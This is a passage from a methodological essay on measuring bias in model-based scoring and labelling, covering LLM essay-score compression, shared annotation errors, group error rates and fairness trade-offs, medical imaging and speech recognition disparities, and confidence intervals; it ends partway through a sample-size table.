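Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found compression in six GPT and Llama models, including GPT-5 mini. They grouped essays by the same human score they used to calculate the errors. They got similar results with the other rater's scores, but this doesn't remove the false slope, because they again used one score for both grouping and calculating errors. Their finding is still credible for the two ASAP sets they used, because these are the two on which Sunkavalli's check confirmed compression.

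Rangel and Davalos report that all 18 open-weight models they tested compressed scores toward the middle of the scale. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97 percent of the models' scores and 85 percent of the human scores. Essays that humans scored 1 received an average of 2.15 from the models, and essays that humans scored 6 received 4.00. Kimi-K2.6 compressed scores like the rest, even though its mean signed error was −0.01. Rangel and Davalos also tested four proprietary models, but on only 50 essays, which is too few to learn much about extreme scores. The best of these models, Claude Fable 5.1, reached a kappa of 0.748, about the same as the agreement between human raters.

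Comparing the spread of model and human scores gives a rough check on whether rater noise could explain this. Random errors make human scores more spread out than the true ones, so even a perfect model's scores would be less spread out than the human scores. If the human agreement of 0.745 is used as a measure of reliability, a perfect model's standard deviation would be √0.745, or 86 percent, of the human one. The typical model's was 62 percent, so noise accounts for only part of the difference in spread.

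Outside essay scoring, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) also found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet gave too few 0s and 5s when scoring clinical material from 0 to 5. Models trained on human scores for the task stayed close to those scores across the whole scale. Since both kinds of model were compared with the same references, noise in the references is unlikely to be the main cause of the shortage of 0s and 5s.

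Compression may come from uncertainty as much as from reluctance to use the ends of a scale. A scorer who can't tell whether an essay deserves a 4 or a 6 can avoid the risk of a two-point error by answering 5. In both cases, the strongest writers receive lower scores than they deserve.

Errors can also vary with a feature of the input other than its quality. Rangel and Davalos divided their essays into fifths by length. The typical model scored the shortest fifth 0.52 points too high and the longest 0.78 points too low. Noise in the human scores can't create this pattern, because it doesn't affect the word count. The human scores correlated strongly with length (0.73), more so than the typical model's scores (0.42). Perhaps longer essays were better and the models underrated them, or perhaps the raters rewarded length for its own sake. Rangel and Davalos point out that models that give length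 less weight may follow the rubric more closely.

### Three essay collections and two prompts

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, report enough measures side by side to show what each one adds. They tested three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and two models from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family. The models scored essays from three collections:

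- ASAP 2.0, with 24,728 essays and one overall score from 1 to 6.
- ELLIPSE, with 6,482 essays by learners of English and separate scores from 1 to 5, in half points, for six traits such as grammar and cohesion.
- DREsS, with 8,487 essays by learners and scores on the same scale for content, organisation and language.

Each model used two prompts. The short prompt listed the traits and the scale, and the full prompt also included the rubric's description of each score level. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose scores agreed best with the human ones.

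| Collection, trait and prompt | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Spread, model / human | Kappa | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, Grammar, short | −1.04 | 1.06 | 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.203 | 0.50 |
| DREsS, Content, short | +0.18 | 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.99 | 0.391 | 0.42 |
| ASAP 2.0, overall, short | −0.39 | 0.73 | 0.72 / 1.01 | 0.533 | 0.62 |
| ASAP 2.0, overall, full | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.91 / 1.01 | 0.601 | 0.61 |

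The last column comes from solving Warrens's formula for ρ. Its values are approximate because Kucia and colleagues averaged their figures over two parts of each collection.

The model's kappa was much lower for grammar (0.20) than for content (0.39), mainly because its grammar scores were offset from the reference scores. The mean absolute error for grammar is barely larger than the size of the mean signed error, so almost every mistake was too harsh, and the bias is large enough to detect in a very small sample. Removing the offset would raise the grammar kappa to about 0.49. The content scores have little offset, so the same correction would raise their kappa only to 0.40. On these figures, the model ranked the essays slightly better by grammar than by content.

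For Content, compression (the narrower spread of the model's scores) explains little of the disagreement with human raters, although Kucia and colleagues suggest it may explain why agreement stays low where the mean signed error is small. Stretching the model's scores to match the human spread would raise kappa only to about 0.42. Most of the disagreement is about how the essays rank against each other.

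They offer two possible reasons for the harsh grammar scores. Human raters may forgive slips when the meaning is clear. The model may also have applied the standard for native speakers, because the prompt didn't mention that the writers were learners. Neither explanation has been tested. If the second is right, the model and the raters were measuring different things, and describing the writers in the prompt might remove much of the bias.

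On ASAP 2.0, the full prompt moved the mean signed error from −0.39 to −0.05 and brought the spread of the model's scores closer to that of the human scores, but the implied correlation hardly changed. The rubric's descriptions therefore seem to have improved the model's use of the scale but not its ability to tell good essays from bad. Mathew and colleagues likewise found that changes to a prompt tended to alter the scores more than the ranking of the essays.

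The full prompt reduced the bias of all five models on ASAP 2.0, but it can't be recommended for every dataset. On ELLIPSE it made Llama 3.1 70B harsher, moving its average bias from −0.66 to −0.83, and on DREsS it moved the average from −0.19 to −0.34. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several traits at once interfere with each other.

Checking the measures against each other can reveal inconsistencies. With the short prompt on ASAP 2.0, exact agreement was 17.4 percent. If all scores were whole numbers, the other 82.6 percent would be wrong by at least one point, and the mean absolute error would be at least 0.83. The published value is 0.73. Either the model returned some fractional scores, although the prompt asked for whole ones, or one of the figures is wrong. With the full prompt, exact agreement rose to 47.1 percent, but part of that increase may be due to the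 model returning more whole-number scores, not to better grading.

Kappa can also make two studies look more consistent than they are. Kucia and colleagues found a kappa of 0.261 for gpt-oss-20b on ASAP 2.0 with the full prompt. Rangel and Davalos found 0.268 with their own prompt and describe their result as a close replication. But the mean signed error was −1.11 in the first study and −0.49 in the second, a difference of 0.62 points on a six-point scale.

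### Twenty annotators with similar accuracy

Labels can also have a hidden bias, which can change a study's conclusion. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) reused 2,459 YouTube replies to news videos that people had labelled for an earlier project. One question was whether replies to satire were more or less rational than replies to other news. Stolwijk and colleagues had four models label the same replies with five prompts each, which made 20 annotators. One prompt was based on the original instructions, three were rewordings of that prompt, and one came from another research team's instructions.

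The annotators scored similarly on the usual measures, and 16 of the 19 in the published table had an accuracy of 84 or 85 percent. But their estimates of how many replies were rational varied widely, and all but four differed significantly from the human figure. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 labeled too few replies as rational with the original prompt and its rewordings, and labeled more as rational with the other team's prompt.

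Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on a rare label. GPT-4o with the original prompt had an accuracy of 85 percent and a macro F1 (the average of the two labels' F1 scores) of 0.63. Together, these figures imply an F1 of about 0.35 for one label, presumably "rational".

In the human labels, rationality had no significant correlation with satire. The correlation was positive in the labels of all 20 annotators, and most of these correlations differed significantly from the human one. A model can shift a correlation this way even if it is equally accurate on satire and other news. Suppose people label 200 of 1,000 replies to satire as rational, and also 200 of 1,000 replies to other news. Among the replies to satire, a model wrongly labels 90 as rational and misses 60 that are. Among the other replies, it wrongly labels 60 as rational and misses 90. The model is 85 percent accurate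 on both groups, but it labels 23 percent of the replies to satire as rational and only 17 percent of the others.

Researchers usually test several configurations and keep the one with the best F1. Stolwijk and colleagues checked whether this would have reduced the bias, which they measured as the difference between the model's correlation and the human correlation. Across all the concepts in the project, they found no significant relationship between F1 and bias. Within some concepts, including rationality and whether a reply was conservative, a higher F1 was associated with more bias.

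That last result is tentative because it rests on at most 20 annotators per concept, from only four models. It may also have a mechanical cause. Random labels have a correlation of about zero with everything, so a useless annotator will seem unbiased when the human correlation is also near zero. This doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4o had one of its best F1 values with the other team's prompt and still gave a correlation close to the human one.

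### Testing for shared errors with simulated annotators

To test whether the errors were random, Stolwijk and colleagues counted how many of the 20 annotators matched the human label on each reply. All 20 matched on about 20 percent of the replies, and at least 15 matched on about 80 percent. They compared these figures with those from four sets of 20 simulated annotators.

The simulation flipped a random 15 percent of the human labels separately for each of 20 annotators, so each annotator was 85 percent accurate and their errors were unrelated. All 20 should then match the human label on only 0.85²⁰, or 4 percent, of replies, while at least 13 should match it on 99 percent. The real models were unanimous far more often, but fewer than 13 of them matched the human label on about a fifth of the replies.

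The next simulation assumed that some replies were easy, so every annotator labelled the unanimous 20 percent correctly and made all its random errors on the rest. This reproduced the unanimous replies. But at least 13 annotators still matched the human label on about 98 percent of replies, so the simulation couldn't account for the replies on which many models contradicted the human label together.

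The other two simulations started from the models' own majority label for each reply. Flipping a random 15 percent of those labels again gave too little unanimity. Flipping labels only among the harder replies gave the best fit of the four simulations. The models thus behaved like annotators who shared one set of answers, different from the human set, and each added their own random errors.

Unrelated errors seldom fall on the same reply. If several models err together on a fifth of all replies, either something about those replies must be misleading them or the human labels are wrong.

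The last simulation's good fit is weaker evidence than the first two simulations' failure, because the majority labels came from the same annotators they were supposed to explain. The simulations also assumed that every annotator was 85 percent accurate, although Llama 3.1 8B was only 45 percent accurate with two of its prompts. Even after allowing for the weaker annotators, only 2 or 3 percent of replies would have fewer than 13 matches. One model's tendencies can't explain the result either. Each model supplied five annotators, so when eight or more contradicted the human label, they must have come from at least two models.

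Shared errors can cancel out in the totals if the models share as many false positives as false negatives. The evidence that the errors lean in one direction here comes from the prevalence estimates and the correlation with satire.

Rangel and Davalos found a milder version of the pattern in essay scoring. The median kappa was 0.529 between two models, 0.630 between models from the same family, and 0.481 between a model and the human raters. Shared compression would raise the agreement between models even if they had nothing else in common, because the scores of two models that both score near the middle of the scale can't differ by much.

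### Whether the human labels could be at fault

If the people who labelled the replies made mistakes, accurate models would contradict them on the same replies and agree with one another, and the simulations would give the same result. The simulations show that the models and the people differ systematically, but they can't show who is right.

Stolwijk and colleagues reply that noise in the human labels can't explain their findings. They argue that F1 and their measure of bias already include that noise, yet bias rose with F1. They add that the results were similar for easier concepts, such as whether a reply was conservative.

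The first argument fails because mistakes by the human coders could produce such a relationship. Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies to satire are truly rational, as are 200 of 1,000 other replies. The coders overlook 100 of the rational replies to satire, so they label 200 replies in each group as rational. A perfect model labels 300 and 200 as rational. Measured against the human labels, it has an F1 of 0.89 and an apparent bias of 10 percentage points. A poor model labels 200 replies in each group as rational, and the coders agree with half of those labels. Its F1 is 0.50 and its apparent bias is zero. The better model has both the higher F1 and the larger apparent bias, which comes entirely from the coders' mistakes.

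The second argument is stronger. People make fewer careless mistakes on easy concepts, so if the pattern persists there, carelessness is a less likely explanation. Coders could still be misreading the text consistently, for example by taking ironic remarks as serious.

The prevalence estimates are better evidence of bias in the models. The models differed widely on how many replies were rational, and at most one of their estimates can be correct, so some of the models must have been biased regardless of the quality of the human labels. But the models agreed on the correlation with satire, so these differences don't show whether that correlation is an error.

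To settle that, new coders could relabel, without seeing any earlier labels, a random sample of the replies on which most models contradicted the human label, mixed with replies on which they didn't. If the coders mostly confirmed the original labels, that would mean the models share a bias. If they mostly agreed with the models, replies to satire may really be more rational, and the original labels would have hidden this.

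## Comparing errors between groups

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still make mistakes that work against one of them. In this invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 comments from each of two groups of writers, and half of each group's comments are toxic.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged (false positives) | 50 of 500 | 90 of 500 |
| Toxic comments missed (false negatives) | 50 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
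| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 2% |
| Share of all comments flagged | 50% | 58% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, or 1 minus the specificity. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses, or 1 minus the sensitivity. The classifier is almost twice as likely to flag a harmless comment from group B as one from group A. A researcher who relied on the classifier's labels would report that toxic comments were 8 percentage points more common in group B, although they are equally common in both groups. Comparing only accuracy would not reveal this problem.

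Conversely, if a group C had 100 false positives and 100 false negatives, the classifier would flag the correct share of its comments, 50 percent, but make twice as many mistakes as in group A. For yes-or-no labels, the evaluator should therefore report the false positive rate and the false negative rate for each group.

### Regressing the errors on group

The false difference of 8 points is a case of the regression result by Ludwig and colleagues mentioned in the first section, which is easy to derive for two groups. As before, m is the model's output and r the reference answer, and e = m − r is the signed error. When a researcher regresses an outcome on membership of group B, the slope is the difference between the two groups' averages. The researcher wants the slope β* for the reference answers but calculates the slope β for the outputs:

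β* = r̄_B − r̄_A,

β = m̄_B − m̄_A.

Every output equals the reference answer plus the error, so the same is true of the averages:

β = (r̄_B + ē_B) − (r̄_A + ē_A) = β* + (ē_B − ē_A) = β* + λ.

Here λ is the slope from regressing the errors on group. In the example, a false positive counts as an error of +1 and a false negative as −1. The average error is (50 − 50)/1,000 = 0 for group A and (90 − 10)/1,000 = 0.08 for group B. The true difference β* is 0, so the researcher finds a difference of 0 + 0.08 = 0.08. If toxic comments were actually 8 percentage points rarer in group B, the same λ would lead the researcher to find no difference.

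The result also holds with more explanatory variables, because each regression coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the explanatory variables. For example, an evaluator of essay scores can add essay length, and the coefficient on group then compares errors on essays of the same length. This narrower comparison can miss a disparity that writers experience. If a model marks short essays too harshly and second-language writers write shorter essays, controlling for length removes the resulting disparity from the coefficient.

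The formula changes when the model's label is the explanatory variable, as in a study of whether toxic comments get more replies. The true coefficient is then multiplied by the slope from regressing the reference answers on the model's labels. In group A, 90 percent of flagged comments and 10 percent of unflagged ones are toxic, so this slope is 0.8. If the classifier's mistakes are otherwise unrelated to replies, the estimated effect will be only 80 percent of the true one, even though the classifier gets group A's share of toxic comments right.

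### Science answers by English learners

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, measured λ under another name. They used 21 questions from a California science test for eighth-graders, with short written answers that people had scored 0, 1 or 2. For each question, they trained several versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on different mixtures of answers. They calculated the mean score gap, which is the average score of other pupils minus that of English learners. The gap in the model's scores minus the gap in the human scores equals the difference between the two groups' mean signed errors.

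| Learners' answers per question | Questions | Human gap | Model trained on natural mix | Model trained on equal mix | Model trained on learners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 6 | 0.539 | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.521 |
| About 1,000 | 5 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.311 | 0.283 |
| About 200 | 10 | 0.490 | 0.466 | 0.373 | 0.143 |

The figures are medians across the questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models neither showed bias nor distorted the gap when they had at least about 1,000 learners' answers.

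The evidence for this is good at 30,000 answers, where the natural mix moved the median gap by only 0.004 points, but weak at 1,000. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose smallest possible p-value with five questions is 0.0625. The result could not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level even if the model had widened the gap on all five.

With about 200 answers, the models trained on an equal mix or on learners alone made the gap significantly too small, which favored learners relative to the other group. The learners-only model had a median accuracy of only 54 percent, and a model whose scores don't separate good answers from bad ones will shrink any gap. But the equal-mix model was as accurate as the natural-mix one, at 76 percent, so poor accuracy doesn't explain its smaller gap.

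Guo and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy and treated a significant difference as a sign of possible bias. But they calculated each accuracy over learners and other pupils together, so the figures can't show whether a model was less accurate for learners, who made up only about 15 percent of the pupils.

### Comparing items with equal reference scores

Two groups can have different mean signed errors even if a model gives equally good essays the same score. For example, a model that compresses the scale might have errors of +0.5 on essays with a reference score of 2, zero on those with a 3 and −0.5 on those with a 4. If 20 percent of native speakers' essays deserve a 2 and 50 percent a 4, their mean signed error is −0.15. If those shares are reversed for second-language writers, their mean signed error is +0.15. This difference of 0.3 is real and would make the gap between the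 groups' average scores look smaller than it is, but it disappears when the evaluator compares only essays with the same reference score.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* compared a model's scores with the bands that ETS had assigned to 1,100 TOEFL essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. Overall agreement hardly varied by language, from 75.6 percent for Italian to 79.8 percent for Turkish, but it varied a lot within the bands.

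| First language | Overall agreement | Agreement, medium band | Agreement, high band | Essays in high band | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 78.4% | 79.3% | 79.8% | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 75.9% | 76.4% | 79.3% | 42% | +0.32 |
| Turkish | 79.8% | 86.7% | 74.4% | 36% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 78.5% | 89.4% | 57.5% | 25% | −0.23 |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% | 17% | −0.34 |

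The offset is how far, in standard deviations, the model's scores for a language are above or below the average for the same ETS band. The model tended to give German speakers higher scores than Japanese speakers in the same band. This made it more accurate on German speakers' high-band essays and less accurate on their medium-band ones, while the reverse was true for Japanese speakers. On the underlying 0-to-5 scale, the model scored speakers of the four European languages higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in every band. The gap was widest for medium essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 for high essays and 0.21 for low ones.

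The number of essays from each group in the model's fine-tuning data doesn't explain the offsets. The data contained 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the offset was −0.34 for Korean speakers and +0.11 for Spanish speakers.

The offsets may partly reflect real differences in quality, as the study acknowledges. ETS published only the bands, and the medium band covers scores of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. If German speakers' medium essays were mostly 3.5s and Japanese speakers' mostly 2.5s, even an unbiased model would produce an offset. This explanation fits the published figures well. Across the 11 languages, the offset correlates at 0.94 with the share of essays in the high band, as expected if stronger groups also score higher within each band. But a model that rewarded features typical of the stronger groups, regardless of essay quality, could produce the same correlation.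 Researchers need the original ETS scores or a second rating of some of the essays to decide between the two explanations.

Exact reference scores don't fully solve the problem if they contain random error. A weak group's essays with a score of 4 include more lucky ones than a strong group's essays with a 4. If the scores have the same reliability in both groups, the expected difference in true quality at equal reference scores is

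(1 − reliability) × (difference between the groups' average scores).

With a reliability of 0.745 and group averages one point apart, even a perfect model would seem to score the weaker group about 0.25 points too low. The evaluator can avoid this by using two raters, as for compression, matching essays on one rater's score and measuring the model's errors against the other's.

### Language models and an older essay scorer

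Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared three language models with PEG, an established scoring program trained on many earlier pupils' essays. The 541 essays came from third- and fourth-graders in an American school district, with scores from 6 to 30. The study examined scoring errors on English learners' essays, both overall and among essays with the same human score.

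| Scorer | Extra absolute error for learners | Extra variation explained by learner status at equal human scores | Kappa, other pupils | Kappa, learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | +0.69* | 0.6% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | −0.21 | 1.0%* | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.24 | 0.9%* | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.35 | 1.6%* | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Asterisks mark statistically significant results. Huang and Wilson conclude that PEG had larger overall disparities, while the language models had subtler ones that appeared only when human scores were equal. The overall difference is clear enough, but the second conclusion is doubtful because Gemini's 0.9 percent is almost the same as PEG's 0.6 percent, even though only Gemini's is significant.

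None of these measures has a sign, so they can't show whether any scorer was too harsh or too generous to learners. A smaller disparity also doesn't make a scorer better for the disadvantaged group. PEG had the largest gap in kappa, but it agreed with the human scores on learners' essays slightly better than GPT-4o did. A school that replaced PEG with GPT-4o to narrow the gap would mostly make other pupils' scores less accurate.

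The results for science answers, TOEFL essays and school essays conflict less than they seem to, because they concern an overall gap in scores, an offset within broad bands and the size of errors. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The tasks also differ, and Guo and colleagues suggest that short science answers depend less on language proficiency, which seems plausible. Their models also learned from human scores on the same questions.

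### Base rates and conflicting criteria

The base rate is the share of positive cases in a group. When base rates differ, error rates usually differ too, even if a model's probabilities are correct for everyone. Suppose a classifier scores each comment's probability of being toxic as either 0.8 or 0.2. In both groups, 80 percent of the comments scored 0.8 and 20 percent of those scored 0.2 are toxic. The classifier flags every comment scored 0.8.

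| | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with 0.8 | 500 | 200 |
| Comments with 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Flagged comments that are toxic | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |

The probabilities are calibrated, so a given probability corresponds to the same share of toxic comments in both groups. But the classifier flags harmless comments three times as often in group D as in group E, and it misses far more toxic comments in group E. The flags also exaggerate the difference in prevalence, giving 30 percentage points instead of 18. A researcher could avoid this exaggeration by averaging the probabilities, which gives the correct prevalence of 50 percent in group D and 32 percent in group E.

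A dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

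Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and found that both were right. She shows that the two findings are connected by the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate and PPV is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. It follows from counting. The true positives are a share p(1 − FNR) of everyone, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each of them, and dividing by the share of negative cases, 1 − p, gives the rate.

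In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value (PPV) were 65 percent and the false negative rate (FNR) 35 percent in both groups, the false positive rate would be 36 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. The developer could equalise the false positive rates only by letting PPV or FNR differ between the groups.

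Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probabilities. They ask for calibration in each group, and for truly positive cases to have the same average probability in both groups, and likewise for truly negative cases. Call these averages y and x. Calibration implies that a group's average probability equals its base rate p, so

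p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

Since x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect predictor, with y = 1 and x = 0, which makes the division impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

The proof doesn't explain every gap in error rates. Groups A and B had equal base rates, so their error rates didn't have to differ. When base rates differ, an evaluator can use Chouldechova's equation to calculate the gap to expect from a classifier with equal PPV and FNR for both groups. If the observed gap is much larger, it needs another explanation.

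*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate can fall because its denominator grows. If group B's writers also posted 500 harmless comments such as "thanks", and the classifier flagged none of them, group B's rate would drop from 18 to 9 percent. That is lower than group A's rate, but the same 90 people would still have lost a comment. A developer could also lower a group's rate by making the predictions for that group worse.

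Error rates compare groups on items with the same reference answer, while calibration compares them on items with the same output, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' risk scores. Which comparison is better depends on the use. Someone who posts harmless comments cares about the false positive rate, while a moderator who sees only flagged comments needs to know how many are really toxic. Either comparison can mislead if the reference answers are worse for one group, which a later section discusses.

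### Missed illness in chest X-rays

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned to read chest X-rays from images and the accompanying reports. On 666 images with reference labels from radiologists, it detected three conditions about as well as, or better than, other board-certified radiologists. But the share of cases it missed varied more by sex, age and race than the average share those radiologists missed.

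The researchers examined the label "no finding" on a much larger set from a Boston hospital. A false positive for this label means the model called an ill patient healthy. The model made this error more often for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women in that age group and women over 80. Groups with more of these errors had fewer errors in which the model called a healthy patient ill.

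Some of the age difference probably comes from base rates. Young patients are more likely to be healthy, so even a calibrated model would tend to call more of those who are ill healthy. Base rates are less likely to explain the contrast with the radiologists, who judged the same patients as the model. That contrast is also less certain than it looks. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which their test can't produce from 666 images. They probably applied it to 1,000 resampled versions of the data as though these were new observations.

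Models can also reproduce group differences well. In *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data*, Mbah, Ho and colleagues studied women with advanced breast cancer, using data that language models or people had extracted from medical records. Black patients got biomarker tests at 0.89 times the rate of white patients in the models' data and 0.91 times in the human data. This suggests a small λ, but the human data covered fewer patients and were compatible with ratios from 0.83 to 0.99. The researchers work for Flatiron Health, which supplied the data.

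### Speech recognition and accents

Transcripts have no signed error, so researchers count the words that a system replaces, leaves out or adds, and divide by the number of words in the reference transcript to get the word error rate. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognition systems made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers in the United States. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it came more from pronunciation than from vocabulary or grammar.

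Newer systems haven't reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those two, the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period.

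Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps larger than a typical speaker would experience, and some of that excess may be due to chance. The systems also came from eight organisations with different aims, so the trend doesn't show one developer's progress. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that newer systems have solved the problem.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compares utterances within one group to find out which features of speech cause the errors. The study ran five systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. Some speakers shortened the end of a word, such as "tes'" for "test", and some left out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Shortening a word mainly led to errors in that word, while leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate of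 the whole utterance more than shortening did. When both features occurred, their effects added up without reinforcing each other, although the data can't rule out a moderate interaction.

Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink. An evaluator who tracked only the average error rate would have missed this.

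### Changing only the group marker

All the comparisons so far use different items for each group, so the groups' essays or X-rays may differ in many ways. In a paired-input test, the evaluator sends the same item twice and changes only a marker of group membership, such as the writer's name. The result is the average difference

(1/n) Σ [m(xᵢ, marker 1) − m(xᵢ, marker 2)],

where xᵢ is the rest of the item. This measures the effect of the marker on the output, and it needs no reference answers.

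Changing the names on essays doesn't measure the disparity in errors between groups. Suppose a model takes off too many marks for missing articles ("a" and "the"), and second-language writers leave them out more often. Changing the names will have no effect, but second-language writers will still get scores that are too low. Conversely, a model may give essays 0.3 points more when the writer has an English name, but this causes no disparity in a school that removes names before scoring.

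A paired difference also doesn't show which output is wrong. If the scores are 4.3 with one name and 4.0 with the other, the model may be too generous to one writer or too harsh to the other. In medicine the outputs sometimes ought to differ, since chest pain has different likely causes at 25 and 75. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies. Several found that diagnoses or recommended treatments changed with the patient's demographics, and four reported no significant bias. To tell whether such a change is a mistake, a researcher needs the right answer for each version of the patient.

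A model may respond to group membership even when the input doesn't state it. *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students’ Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) used more than 25,000 student essays and found that GPT-4o could to some extent tell from an essay whether its writer was a native speaker. GPT-4o made larger errors in scoring non-native writers when it correctly identified them as non-native. Recognising the writers may have changed the scores, but essays with many signs of a second language are also easier to identify and may be harder to score, which would produce the same pattern. Telling the model the writer's background for a random half of the essays would show whether that information affects the scores, but not whether the model uses its own guesses the same way.

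Some markers are hard to change without changing something else. A name can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, so several names per group are better than one. Rewriting an essay in a dialect may alter its meaning or quality. Recordings come closer to a true pair when everyone reads the same text, as in the Speech Accent Archive, one of the collections that Metzger and colleagues used. Word choice then can't explain a gap in errors, but voices, microphones and familiarity with the text still can.

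An evaluator who makes the pairs from items in the reference sample can answer both questions together. The difference within each pair gives the effect of the marker, and the signed errors show which version is closer to the reference answer.

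## Separating bias from chance

A model can look biased just because the evaluator happened to draw essays that the model overrates. Another random draw would give a different mean signed error, even with the same model, prompt and raters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. The evaluator uses the sample to estimate the model's mean error in that population.

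### Confidence intervals

If the errors on n essays have a standard deviation of s, the 95 percent confidence interval for the bias is

mean signed error ± 1.96 × s/√n.

Suppose the errors on 100 essays have a mean of +0.15 points and a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from −0.01 to +0.31, so the data are compatible with both no bias and a bias of 0.3 points. A result is significant at the 5 percent level if this interval excludes zero, but here the interval narrowly includes it.

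The interval allows only for chance in the choice of essays. If the reference answers are biased, adding essays narrows the interval around the wrong value. When a judge supplies the reference answers, its errors add uncertainty, which a later section covers.

For the difference between two groups, the interval is

difference in mean signed errors ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Suppose that in a sample of 100 essays from each group, the mean error is +0.20 for native speakers and −0.05 for second-language writers, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both. The difference is 0.25, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.47, which is evidence of a disparity. The two groups' separate intervals overlap (0.04 to 0.36 and −0.21 to 0.11), so anyone judging by the overlap would miss the disparity. The opposite mistake is to infer a disparity because one group's bias is significant and the other's is not. If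 the means were +0.17 and +0.14, only the first would be significant, but the groups would differ by just 0.03 points.

### Two models on the same items

An evaluator who compares two models should run both on the same essays and calculate the difference essay by essay. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, then

variance of the difference = (s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B)/n.

When two models score the same essays, an evaluator can subtract one model's error from the other's on each essay and average the differences. With 100 essays, standard deviations of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, the standard error of that average is 0.080, compared with 0.113 if the errors were uncorrelated. Doubling the number of essays would reduce the standard error by the same amount. The correlation is usually positive, partly because a mistake in a reference answer shifts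 both models' errors equally, and this shift cancels out in the subtraction.

Miller also recommends this method, but his worked example understates how much it reduces variance. He reports that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12, a cut of half. The error carries over to his sample-size example, where detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models would take about 727 questions under his assumptions, not 969.

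Native speakers and second-language writers wrote different essays, so an evaluator can't pair their errors in this way. Detecting a disparity between the two groups therefore tends to require a larger sample than comparing models.

### How many items to collect

Power is the probability of getting a significant result if a bias of a given size exists. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the number of items needed to detect a bias of δ is

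n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. A comparison of two groups needs twice as many items in each group, because both means are uncertain. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the formula gives these approximate numbers:

| Bias or difference to detect | Essays for one mean | Essays in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|
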